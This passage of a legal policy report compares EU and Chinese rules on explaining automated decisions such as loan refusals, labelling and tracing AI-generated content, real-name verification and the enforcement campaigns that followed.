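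The Court held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism works and of its result (paragraph 57). The company must explain the procedure and principles it "actually applied" to the person's data (paragraph 58), so that the person can understand which data it used (paragraph 61). If the score sent to CK differed from the one that led to the refusal, Dun & Bradstreet had to explain how it arrived at the score that led to the refusal (paragraph 65).

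A formula alone does not meet this standard. An expert appointed by the Vienna court had wanted CK to receive the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data get the same value (paragraph 24). The CJEU ruled that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible (paragraph 59). A lender that printed out all the branches of 500 decision trees would disclose the whole model without explaining the decision.

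The lender also cannot refuse to explain its model because the model is too complicated (paragraph 61). This is stricter than the 2019 ethics guidelines, which call for explanations only "to the extent possible". The Court did not specify how a company should explain a model whose principles its own engineers cannot state.

The Vienna court had also considered the expert's view that CK should see scores calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after her own, so that she could check the explanation (paragraph 25). The CJEU did not require this. People can check whether the company holds correct data about them (paragraph 63), but they mostly have to trust the company that the explanation itself is true, or ask an authority to investigate.

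### Two true counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation states which change in the input would have changed the output. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed it in 2017 as a way to explain a decision without describing the inside of the model. In paragraph 62, the CJEU accepted that a national court could find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell people the extent to which different personal data would have changed the result, but it did not make this method compulsory.

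In the penalty-point example, everyone gets 10 points, or 50 with both a late payment and a short credit history, and the lender refuses anyone with 30 or more. To find a counterfactual, the software searches for the file *x*′ that is closest to the applicant's file *x* and would be accepted:

minimise *d*(*x*, *x*′) subject to *s*(*x*′) < 30

where *s* is the score and *d* measures how different the two files are. The refused applicant has both problems, so the search finds two answers:

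- Without the late payment, the applicant would have had 10 points and got the loan.
- With a longer credit history, the applicant would have had 10 points and got the loan.

Both statements are true. If *d* counts the facts that have to change, they are also equally close, and whoever writes the letter can choose between them. Suppose the applicant paid on time but a bank recorded the payment as late. The statement about the late payment would prompt the applicant to look up the bank transfer, have the error corrected and contest the refusal. The statement about the credit history would give the applicant no reason to dispute anything, so they would wait for the history to grow and never learn that an error led to the refusal.

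The software's settings can determine this choice without anyone intending it. Suppose the lender ignores late payments after 12 months and treats a history as short until it reaches 36 months. The applicant's late payment was three months ago, so it will stop counting in nine months. The history is 30 months long, so it will stop being short in six. If *d* measures waiting time, the software will report only the short history, because that wait is shorter. This is useful advice for somebody whose file is correct, but it conceals the late payment, which is the one fact this applicant could challenge. A lender that wants few disputes also has a reason to prefer this explanation.

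A duty to give "a counterfactual" is therefore too weak. The lender should have to list every change that would by itself have reversed the decision, or at least every such change that involves a fact the person might dispute. With many inputs the list could get long, but the lender can group related facts and put the disputable ones first.

Counterfactuals can also reveal differences between decision rules that Shapley values do not. The other lender's rule, which refuses people for either problem alone, gives the same Shapley values, but both facts would have to change for the applicant to be approved.

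However, a counterfactual does not guarantee that a later application will succeed. If the applicant returns in six months with a longer history, the lender may have lowered its cut-off or retrained the model. Some counterfactuals, such as "You would have got the loan if you were a man", are useless as advice but strong evidence of discrimination. A lender is unlikely to volunteer that statement, so a supervisor should run its own tests of how changing details such as the applicant's sex affects the decision.

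### Trade secrets

SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet both invoked trade secrets. Under EU law, a trade secret is information that is secret, has commercial value because it is secret, and is subject to reasonable steps to keep it so. Austrian law, as a rule, denied people access to their data if access would endanger a company's business secret. The CJEU rejected any such general exclusion and required case-by-case decisions (paragraph 75).

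A company that considers part of an explanation secret must give that part to the supervisory authority or a court (paragraph 76). The authority or court weighs the company's interests against the applicant's and may order full or partial disclosure. The same applies if the explanation contains other people's personal data. The balancing should not leave the applicant with no information (paragraph 72). The Court did not specify whether the company has to approach the authority as soon as it withholds something or only once the applicant complains.

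Under this procedure, the authority can demand all the information it needs, including the model, and its staff are bound to secrecy. If it has the necessary experts, it could therefore test the explanation on the model, which the applicant cannot do.

Counterfactuals reduce the conflict with trade secrets because they reveal a model's results for one file and similar files, not the whole formula. They protect very simple models less. The penalty-point model distinguishes only four kinds of file, and an applicant who receives both counterfactuals knows the results for three of them. Two counterfactuals would reveal very little about a model with a hundred inputs.

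### What the lender should send

When the applicant asks why the software refused the loan, the GDPR normally gives the lender one month to answer. A good answer would contain the following.

| Content | Basis | What the lender could write |
|---|---|---|
| Data used | Article 15(1); *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, paragraphs 61 and 63 | One late payment three months before the application; a credit history of 30 months |
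| Procedure and principles | Paragraph 58 | Everyone gets 10 points, or 50 with both a late payment in the past 12 months and a history under 36 months; we refuse at 30 or more |
| Result | Paragraph 57 | You had 50 points, so the software refused the loan |
| Effect of different data | Paragraph 62 | Without the late payment, or with a history of at least 36 months, you would have had 10 points and got the loan |
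| Significance and consequences | Article 15(1)(h) | You can apply again at any time, and we do not pass the score on to other companies |
| Human review | Article 22(3) | This employee can correct the data and reverse the decision |

If a credit agency supplied a decisive score, the applicant can also ask the agency how it arrived at that score. The lender should name the agency in its answer, since the lender probably cannot explain the score.

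### Using the explanation to contest the decision

The CJEU derived the required content of an explanation from its purpose, which is to let people express a view on a decision and contest it. They cannot properly do either without understanding the reasons for the decision (paragraphs 55 and 56). Schmude and colleagues interviewed 14 experts in the regulation and design of AI, who similarly considered the link between explaining and contesting decisions essential to making either effective.

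How much the explanation helps depends on what the applicant disputes. If the late payment is an error, the data and the first counterfactual are enough. If the lender counted a 40-month history as short, the applicant also needs the 36-month limit. But the applicant may think it unfair to penalise short histories at all, because they are common among young people and recent immigrants. In that case, the letter shows only that the lender applied its rule correctly, and the applicant would also need the reasons for the rule and figures on whom it excludes.

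Schmude and colleagues distinguish individual from collective contestation, and the collective kind is better suited to challenging the rule, because a consumer organisation can collect hundreds of letters and look for a pattern, while a refused applicant sees only one result. The experts also warned that explanation and contestation achieve little if the policy behind a system conflicts with the values they are meant to protect.

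Article 22(3) lets the applicant contest the refusal before a human who can reconsider it, but it does not give them a right to the loan. If the reviewer has only a minute for each complaint, the second decision may be no better than the first.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

A lender can avoid the GDPR's rules on automated decisions by having an employee genuinely decide each case, but Article 86 of the AI Act covers that situation. According to Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for deployers, an affected person can obtain clear and meaningful explanations of a high-risk system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, as under the GDPR, and the person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

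The right to an explanation under Article 86 does not require a solely automated decision, so it still applies when the employee approves the outcome. Her involvement also does not change whether the assistant counts as high-risk. The Commission's draft guidelines classify a system by its intended purpose and, as Kowalski (2026) explains in *AI Act*, treat human oversight as a requirement for high-risk systems. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so it mainly matters for decisions in which a person takes a real part.

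The lender might explain that the assistant read the application, the credit report and the lending policy and drafted a refusal, which an employee approved unchanged. The main elements of the decision were the late payment, the short credit history and the rule against lending to people with both. To describe the assistant's role honestly, the lender should also say that employees change very few of its drafts, because an applicant could otherwise imagine a much more thorough review.

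This may demand less than the GDPR does. The "main elements" are those of the lender's decision, so the lender could argue that giving the relevant facts and policy rules is enough, even if nobody knows what led the model to its draft.

### Whether Article 86 already applies

Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, the AI Act's general start date, because the Digital Omnibus did not postpone it. The official text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), moves only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III to the later dates for high-risk systems. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and the Omnibus amends nothing between Articles 77 and 95. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* also describes the delay as limited to Chapter III.

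The right in Article 86 probably gives applicants very little against a private lender so far. It applies only to high-risk systems, and the Omnibus postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk until 2 December 2027. A bigger obstacle is the new Article 111(2), which covers systems already on the market by then. It exempts their operators, including deployers, from the whole Act and not only from the high-risk duties. Read literally, it therefore exempts the lender from Article 86 too, as long as the lender does not change the system's design.

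An applicant could reply that the exemption is meant for product requirements. Recital 39 of the amending regulation describes it in terms of selling further copies of a system without additional requirements or certification. Answering a question about a decision costs the lender far less than redesigning its software. This argument fits the exemption's purpose, but the wording favours the lender, and the courts will have to settle the question.

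A lender willing to explain a decision may still lack the information to do so. Deployers depend on the instructions that providers must supply under Article 13 of the AI Act, and that duty has been postponed. A lender that buys scoring software now should therefore require the information in the contract. The GDPR already requires an explanation of fully automated refusals, and the Omnibus on AI expressly leaves that requirement intact.

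### Proposed changes to the GDPR

In November 2025, the Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 of the GDPR as a list of conditions under which companies may automate decisions. Companies could rely on the exception for contracts even if a human could have made the decision. That would make automated refusals easier to justify, but it would not by itself remove the duty to explain them.

The member states seem less keen on this change. An early compromise text had apparently dropped the new structure of Article 22, according to the digital rights network EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026) that it had agreed its negotiating position on 21 October, and it now has to negotiate with Parliament. The privacy organisation noyb analysed more than 1,000 parliamentary amendments to the proposed privacy rules in its *Ranking*,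 and so many amendments make the final text hard to predict. Until the new rules take effect, lenders have to follow the present Article 22 and the Court's two judgments.

The Commission has also proposed a change that could matter more to refused applicants. It would let companies reject access requests from people who abuse this right for purposes other than data protection. *Digitaler Omnibus* (Turki, 2026) reports on a trade union institute's study, which concludes that the proposal would weaken employees' data protection rights, and notes that Uber drivers have used access requests to defend their rights as workers. Under the proposal, a lender might object that an applicant wants the explanation only to sue.

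### What an applicant can expect in practice

A refused applicant can get nearly everything needed to contest the decision if the lender uses a readable model. If the model is opaque, the lender can still truthfully list the data, the score and the cut-off, and test counterfactuals by rerunning the model. Attaching a chart of SHAP values would not satisfy the Court, because these values may not show what would have changed the result. A lender that cannot describe the principles its model applied should use a simpler model or have employees make the decision themselves.

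Enforcement is slow. In a dispute about a 10-euro phone contract, an Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had failed to inform CK properly. The ruling became final, but the City of Vienna refused to enforce it, and the CJEU's judgment came more than five years after the original ruling. Few refused borrowers will pursue a case for that long. Most will benefit only if lenders send proper explanations without being sued. Supervisors can encourage this with fines, since the GDPR allows up to 20 million euros or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaches of these rights.

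### Why most generated text falls outside

Both rights apply only to decisions about a particular person, such as decisions about a loan, job or benefits. A chatbot's essay, a newspaper's AI-written summary and the false coup video are not such decisions, so nobody can use these rights to ask why the system produced them. Someone whom a chatbot falsely calls a criminal may be able to demand a correction under the GDPR, but normally has no right to learn why the model made the false claim.

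An AI-written text can trigger a duty to explain when somebody acts on it. Suppose a firm sells AI-written reports on prospective tenants, and landlords reject almost everyone the firm describes as risky. Under the reasoning in SCHUFA, the report could itself be an automated decision. The firm would then have to explain how it reached that assessment, but not why the model chose one adjective over another.

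Article 86 is also narrower because it covers only high-risk systems. Kowalski notes that the provider assesses whether its system falls under an exception for narrow or preparatory tasks. A provider might claim this exception for software that only summarises job applications. That claim fails if the software profiles candidates, for instance by assessing how well each would do the job. But if the software only puts every CV into the same format and mistakenly leaves out a candidate's best qualification, the employer may reject her without owing her an explanation under Article 86.

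## Complying with China's rules on labels, records and explanations

On 24 November 2026 China's Ministry of Public Security publicised ten cases of AI-made rumours. Global Times' *China’s MPS details 10 cases of AI-generated online rumors* (2026) reports that in one case a user surnamed Ma tried to gain followers with an AI-generated video of the glass-bottomed bridge in Zhangjiajie Grand Canyon breaking apart while tourists fled. Police took "criminal compulsory measures", a legal category that ranges from bail to arrest. The video closely resembles the one of the false coup in Paris, whose maker might not have to label it under EU law. In China, the company behind the generator, the platform and the user all have duties, and the authorities can use the companies' records to find the user.

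Most of the labelling rules are in two texts, both in force since 1 September 2025. The first is the Labelling Measures, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, issued with three other authorities. Their Chinese text is in the CAC's *关于印发《人工智能生成合成内容标识办法》的通知* (2025). The second is the mandatory national standard GB 45438-2025, the Standardization Administration of China's *网络安全技术 人工智能生成合成内容标识方法* (2025), which contains the technical details.

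### From the generator to the platform

If someone uses a Chinese app to generate a video of a collapsing bridge, the app's operator must add a visible label because the clip could mislead the public. The label must appear in the opening frame and beside the player, and any downloaded file must also contain it.

The standard requires the label to combine "AI", or the Chinese term for it, with the word for "generated" or "synthesised". The label must be at an edge or corner of the picture and stay there for at least two seconds, and the height of its characters must be at least 5% of the length of the picture's shortest side. In a video 1,080 pixels wide, the characters must be at least 54 pixels high. The other 18 seconds of the clip need no text in the picture, so anyone can remove the label by trimming the opening. Audio can carry a spoken notice or the rhythm "short-long, short-short",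 which is Morse code for "AI", though few listeners will recognise it.

The operator must also write a hidden label into the file's metadata. It has seven fields.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Label | 1 if the content is AI-made, 2 if it may be, 3 if somebody suspects it |
| ContentProducer | Name or code of the generator's provider |
| ProduceID | The provider's unique number for this content |
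| ReservedCode1 | Optional security information from the provider, such as a signature |
| ContentPropagator | Name or code of the platform |
| PropagateID | The platform's unique number for this content |
| ReservedCode2 | Optional security information from the platform |

A separate technical guide specifies where these fields go in JPEG, PNG and other image formats, according to Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 adopted guidelines on identification methods for AI generated synthetic image content*.

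None of the fields identifies the user. "ContentProducer" means whoever offers the generator to the public, not the person who made the clip. The content number can still lead to the user if the provider's records link it to an account.

The metadata are a weaker record than signed Content Credentials. Anyone can read the fields without the provider's help, but without a signature anyone can also rewrite them. A file may contain only one such label, which has room for one platform's details. If the clip moves from Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, to Weibo, Weibo's details will probably overwrite Douyin's.

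The Measures encourage watermarks but do not require them, whereas signatories to the EU code must combine a watermark with metadata for most content. The CAC explained in a Q&A published with the Measures that watermarks in media files and hidden labels in plain text were still technically difficult or could raise companies' costs.

When the user uploads the clip, the platform has to check it and sort it into one of three groups.

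| What the platform finds | Notice beside the clip |
|---|---|
| Metadata that identify the clip as AI-made | It is AI-generated |
| No such metadata, but the user declares that AI made it | It may be AI-generated |
| Neither, but a visible label or other traces of AI | It is suspected of being AI-generated |

In all three cases the platform adds its own name or code and a content number to the metadata. If the platform finds nothing, the clip appears without a notice. A dishonest user can therefore strip the metadata, trim the opening, say nothing, and hope that the platform's detection software fails. The software can also flag genuine footage by mistake, and the Measures provide no way to appeal a "suspected" notice.

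Users who post AI content must declare it and use the platform's labelling function. This applies to private individuals as well as professionals, including people who run an open-weight model at home, where no provider adds a label. The Measures prohibit maliciously removing, altering, forging or concealing labels, and supplying tools for doing so. App stores must ask developers whether their apps generate AI content and must check their labelling documents.

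### Content without a visible label

Article 9 of the Measures lets a provider supply content without the visible "AI-generated" label if the user asks, as a film studio might for its footage. The user agreement must first set out the user's labelling duties and responsibility for use. The provider must then keep relevant logs, including information about whom it supplied (提供对象信息), for at least six months.

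English accounts of Article 9 are unreliable. The guide by Tech Jacks Solutions lists "6-month log retention for all labeled content", which is almost the reverse of the rule, because the article covers content supplied without a visible label. AGORA's translation, *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), gets the scope right but omits the words about the recipient. A provider that relied on it might log the request but not who received the content, which an investigator would need to know.

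A provider cannot assume that it may delete all other records. The Deep Synthesis Provisions require providers of generative services to keep logs in line with other laws, and the Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to keep network logs for at least six months. Neither specifies that a log must contain every prompt and output. Article 11 of the 2023 Interim Measures on generative AI also forbids providers from unlawfully retaining prompts and usage records that can identify a user. A provider therefore needs a legal reason for each kind of record it keeps, and Article 9 of the labelling measures provides one only for clips without a visible label.

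The exception covers only the visible label, so the provider must still write the metadata. According to the CAC's explanation, a user who wants to publish the clip must first declare the content and add a visible label. The duty to label therefore passes to the user, whereas under the EU's exception for edited text, an editor's responsibility replaces the label.

Six months may be too short here, as it may be for the lender's logs. If the user waits longer than six months to post the clip, an investigator may have to start from the account that posted it.

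### Real names and algorithm filing

The company hosting that account can normally trace it to a verified person, though other users may see only a nickname. The CAC and two ministries issued the Deep Synthesis Provisions (*互联网信息服务深度合成管理规定*, 2022), which took effect on 10 January 2023. "Deep synthesis" covers AI that generates or edits text, images, sound, video or virtual scenes. Under Article 9, providers must verify users' real identities, for instance through a mobile phone or identity card number, and may not offer publishing functions to unverified users. Social media platforms have a similar duty under the Cybersecurity Law.

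Identity checks don't prove who was using an account. Someone may have borrowed, bought or stolen it, so an investigator needs other evidence before treating the registered owner as the author.

Algorithm filing makes the company traceable. According to Xie, Ren and Zhou (2026), in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, an overview from the law firm Han Kun, the duty applies to recommendation and deep synthesis services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capability", and to companies that supply deep synthesis technology. Under the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, within ten working days of launching its service, a provider must submit its name, the type of algorithm, the field of use, a self-assessment for the regulator and a description for publication. It must then display its filing number.

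A filing describes a service, so it cannot show which version made the bridge video or what the user typed. The Labelling Measures require providers to include their labelling documents when they file an algorithm or undergo a safety assessment.

### Who can demand an explanation

Chinese law contains several duties to explain an algorithm, and they benefit different people.

| Rule | What the company must explain | To whom |
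|---|---|---|
| Personal Information Protection Law, Article 24 | An automated decision with a major effect on a person's rights and interests | The affected person, on request |
| 2022 recommendation rules, Article 16 | The service's basic principles, purpose and main mechanisms | Users and the public |
| 2022 recommendation rules, Article 17 | The use of an algorithm that has a major effect on a user's rights and interests | The user |
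| 2023 Interim Measures on generative AI, Article 19 | Training data sources, size and types, the rules for labelling the data, and how the algorithm works | The authorities, during an inspection |

A loan applicant in China would rely on Article 24, which has applied since November 2021. The law's definition of automated decision-making expressly includes assessing a person's credit status. If a lender's software refuses the loan, the applicant can ask for an explanation. The applicant can also reject a decision made solely by automated means, in effect demanding that a person decide.

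Article 24 does not specify whether the lender must explain the particular refusal or can simply describe the software in general terms. The EU's Court of Justice has largely settled that question for the GDPR, but no comparably prominent Chinese judgment has settled it for Article 24. An applicant's right to a specific reason is therefore less certain in China.

The duty in the recommendation rules to publish basic principles is much easier to meet. A video platform can state that it ranks clips by predicted viewing time, likes and similarity to earlier choices. This tells users roughly how the feed works, but not why the bridge video appeared in theirs.

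Under the *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法*, the 2023 Interim Measures on generative AI, providers must give their detailed explanation to the state. Inspectors can ask how a provider trained its model and how the algorithm works, and must keep trade secrets and personal information confidential. The inspection article does not entitle an applicant to an explanation of a refusal letter written by a language model. Nor does it entitle inspectors to an account of what caused a particular letter, because the items it lists describe the model in general.

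Courts and regulators have enforced some of these ideas, though mostly outside Article 24. In a case the Beijing Internet Court publicised in September 2025, a platform's software had classified a user's short post as unlabelled AI text, and the platform hid the post and suspended the account for a day. The court held that the platform had to give a reasonable explanation of the automated result and, because it had not, had to withdraw the penalty. The user had sued for breach of contract, so the ruling does not define the right in Article 24, but the same reasoning would help anyone whose genuine video receives a "suspected" notice and a penalty.

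Regulators have concentrated on general disclosure. From November 2024 to February 2025, the CAC and three other authorities ran a campaign that, among other things, pressed platforms to publish how their algorithms work. Such campaigns can improve the descriptions on a platform's website, but they don't help a person find out why a lender refused them a loan.

### Enforcement since September 2025

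The authorities have enforced the labelling rules far more visibly than the duties to explain. More than five months after the labelling rules took effect, they announced an enforcement action against unlabelled AI content. *China cracks down on unlabeled AI content on Weibo, Douyin* (Li, 2026) calls it the first major action disclosed under the rules, and TechNode's *China cyberspace regulators crack down on unlabeled AI generated content* (2026) gives the totals. The OECD's *China Removes 98,000 Accounts for Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (2026) reports that a larger figure followed in May.

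Two other campaigns overlap with the labelling rules. One concerns labels on short videos, and CCTV News' *中央网信办从严处置一批短视频内容标注不规范的账号和平台* (2026) gives figures for it. The other began in April 2026 and targets AI misuse in general. Hong Kong China News Agency's *中國網信辦整治AI應用亂象* (2026) reports the results of its first phase, and Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reports those of the second.

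| Reported | Target | Accounts penalised or removed | Other results |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Unlabelled AI content | 13,421 | More than 543,000 items removed |
| May 2026 | AI videos and other content without proper labels | More than 98,000 | |
| July 2026 | Missing or wrong labels on short videos | More than 21,000 | More than 241,000 videos removed; 1.275 million labels corrected or added |
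| First phase, from April 2026 | AI misuse in general | More than 26,000 | More than 6 million items removed; action against more than 14,000 AI products |
| Second phase, to September 2026 | AI misuse in general | More than 49,000 | More than 5.61 million items removed; action against more than 2,400 websites and apps |

Adding these figures together could count some accounts twice, because the campaigns may overlap. The figures also measure different things. The short-video campaign covers staged scenes as well as AI content, and the cases that CCTV News lists involve actors posing as struggling delivery riders or quarrelling relatives. The campaign against AI misuse covers impersonation, violent content and harm to children, whether or not the content had a label. The OECD figure comes from an incident monitor whose summary is AI-generated, so its attribution of all 98,000 accounts to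 missing labels may be unreliable.

The totals show a great deal of activity but not the compliance rate, which depends on how many AI-made posts were online and how many had the right label. The 1.275 million corrections in about two months suggest that missing and wrong labels were common on short videos, months after the AI rules began to apply. An audit like those of Western platforms would be more informative than another total of removals.

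Xinhua reports that Douyin, Weibo and other platforms expanded the databases they use to recognise manipulated faces and cloned voices. Chatbot providers, including ByteDance and Alibaba, tightened their labelling, and phone makers rechecked the apps already listed in their app stores. This account comes from the regulator, which has an interest in showing that its campaign worked.

Ma's case involved a different kind of enforcement, aimed mainly at the false story and the alarm it caused rather than at the missing label, although a correct label might have prevented the panic. In August, police publicised 14 cases of rumours about businesses, several of them involving AI. Xinhua's *China highlights AI-related content in crackdown on online rumors targeting businesses* (2026) reports that most of the people involved received administrative penalties and one faced criminal charges. Chinese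 courts have also held users responsible, as in the judgment covered by China Daily's *Court holds users liable for generated content online* (2026).

The Labelling Measures set no fines themselves but refer to the penalties in other laws. A company therefore has to work out which law it breaks by omitting a label before it can estimate the cost. It may worry more about an order to suspend its service or remove its app than about a fine.

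### Rules of 2026 on human-like services and agents

In April 2026 the CAC and four other authorities published Interim Measures for services that imitate a person's character and offer continuing emotional interaction, such as AI companions. The measures took effect on 15 July. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), providers must label their content, make clear that the user is talking to an AI, and display a reminder after every two consecutive hours of use. They must also keep network logs as the law requires, and obtain information such as the user's age and a guardian or emergency contact.

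The provider must submit a safety assessment to the provincial regulator before launch, and again when it reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. If no other law sets a penalty, a provider that refuses to correct a violation, or commits a serious one, risks a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. The maximum rises to 200,000 yuan, about 30,000 US dollars, if the violation endangers life or health and causes harm. These fines are small for a large technology company, but the authorities can also stop the service.

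The rules do not cover customer service or work assistants that involve no continuing emotional interaction, so they would not apply to the lender's chatbot. They still affected ordinary users of general chatbots. ByteDance and Alibaba closed the functions for user-made agents in Doubao and Qwen on the day the rules took effect, and Tencent had done the same in Yuanbao on 30 June. In *AI拟人化新规正式落地* (Song and Wen, 2026), the Peking University law professor Xue Jun attributes the closures mainly to compliance costs and uncertainty. He points out that nobody has clearly defined when a conversation becomes emotional interaction. A vague duty can thus lead a company to withdraw a service instead of improving its labels.

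Rules for agents that carry out tasks are less developed. In May 2026, the CAC and two other authorities published opinions on agents. According to a translation by Sinocism, a newsletter on China, the opinions call for tools to detect, block and recover from non-compliant behaviour, and support standards that let agents work together. They mostly set out a programme for future rules rather than duties that an injured person could enforce.

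A more specific November notice from the industry ministry covers phones, tablets and wearable devices with pre-installed agents, according to Zhou (2026), in *工业和信息化部：加强智能体终端设备进网管理*. It tightens control over the permissions agents use and the tasks they carry out, and calls for risk assessments. App developers are to declare whether they allow agents to operate their apps. This declaration would help establish whether an agent had permission to enter a banking app, for example, but not who told it to make a payment.

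China is likely to require more filing. The law professor Zhao Jingwu explains in Legal Daily's *合理配置智能体应用中网络安全保护义务* (2026) that a national plan for 2026 to 2030 calls for better assessment and filing of agents, human-like services, and models that run on a user's device. On-device models will be difficult to cover with any duty that relies on a provider's logs, because the provider may never receive the user's requests.

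### How the records differ from the EU's

Both systems mark the content without putting the user's name in the mark. They differ in what surrounds it.

| Question | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|
| Whom does the mark name? | Nobody, unless the provider chooses to add its name | The generator's provider and the platform, by name or code |
| Who can identify the provider? | Usually anyone with access to the right detector | Anyone who can read the file's metadata, if they survive |
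| Does the provider verify the user's identity? | Article 50 does not require it | Yes, before it offers publishing functions |
| Who can look up the user? | Investigators who have powers under other laws, if account records exist | Police and other authorities, from the companies' records; courts can order disclosure in a civil case |
| What do companies store about generated content? | Output logs are optional under the code, with limited retention | Recipient logs for at least six months if the content has no visible label; other logs under general laws |

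The Chinese metadata are more useful to a viewer who has the original file, because they always contain the provider's name or code. But viewers usually have only a copy from a platform, where metadata often disappear, so the EU code's watermark is more likely to show them which generator made the clip.

For an investigator, the verified account matters more than the mark, because the platform can identify which account uploaded the clip first. That can lead to a suspect even when the file has lost all its marks. EU authorities may find only an email address and the IP address of a public network. The Chinese approach is weaker when the clip comes from abroad. A user in Burkina Faso with a non-Chinese generator and platform has no Chinese account to trace, and Chinese platforms can only label or remove the copies.

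For loan decisions, by contrast, EU law gives the applicant a better-defined explanation than Chinese law does. China's most detailed explanation duty, in the 2023 Interim Measures, is owed to inspectors.

### Anonymity and free expression

Critics of real-name rules fear that people will avoid lawful speech that the authorities dislike if they know the authorities can identify them. David Kaye, then the United Nations special rapporteur on freedom of expression, argued in 2015 that anonymity protects the freedom to hold and express opinions, and he urged states not to make identification a condition of access to online services. The content number adds to this concern because it may link a satirical clip to the account that generated it, even if the account's owner shared the clip only in a private group and another member passed it on.

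The official reasons concern deception and responsibility. The CAC says the Labelling Measures should make clear which content is AI-generated, who generated it and where it came from. The announcement on zgm.cn describes labels as a way to alert the public and trace sources. These aims respond to real harm. In China.com.cn's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026), the CAC lists accounts that faked disaster scenes, misled elderly people with virtual salespeople, or used the faces of public figures in sexualised videos. Someone whose face appears in such a video needs to know whom to hold responsible, and an "AI-generated" label does not identify that person.

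The same notice shows why critics worry about how the authorities will use tracing. Its first group of cases concerns AI remakes of classic novels, such as *Journey to the West*, that changed the main characters and added lurid plots to attract viewers. The EU's labelling rules treat evident satire and fiction more leniently, and a poor parody of a classic would normally be lawful. The Interim Measures also prohibit generating content that damages the country's image or incites subversion of state power. Investigators can use the same account records to find someone who mocked an official as they would to find someone who faked a bridge collapse.

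Officials can reply that not everyone needs to see a user's identity. In July 2025, China introduced a national network identity that lets people prove who they are with a string of letters and digits. Under the Ministry of Public Security's *国家网络身份认证公共服务管理办法* (2025), this identifier contains no readable personal details, so fewer companies need to hold identity card data. The scheme is voluntary and can reduce the damage from a platform leak, but users are not anonymous to the state, which runs it. In 2024, Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua University, compared the draft measures to installing a monitor on everyone's online activity, and her post soon disappeared from Weibo.

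A draft revision of the main rules on internet services would require providers to keep verifying account information after registration, according to CCTV News' *涉网络AI、未成年人保护等 新管理办法草案征求意见* (2026). In the same report, the legal scholar Wang Limei defends this as a way to remove fake and mass-registered accounts. That would make it harder to spread a false video through many accounts, but it would also affect people who have a single account and a good reason to hide their name.

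South Korea's experience gives some reason to doubt that identification deters abuse. Large websites there had to verify commenters' identities until the Constitutional Court struck down the rule in 2012. The court found no meaningful fall in illegal posts and considered the restriction on speech disproportionate to the benefit. That evidence is about comments, however, and an AI-made video can do more damage than an insult. It also concerns deterrence more than investigation, so it does not refute the claim that registered accounts help the police find someone like Ma.

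There is therefore a stronger case for naming the provider and the platform than for verifying every user. Naming a company in the metadata exposes no private speaker and shows victims where to complain. The risk to users depends on who can obtain their identities and for which offences. Chinese police can require a company's help without a court order, and the prohibited content includes political speech. A legislator who wanted content numbers without that risk could keep logs only briefly, require a court order for each lookup, and limit lookups to offences such as fraud, impersonation and false emergency reports. A later government could still relax those limits and search any records already kept.
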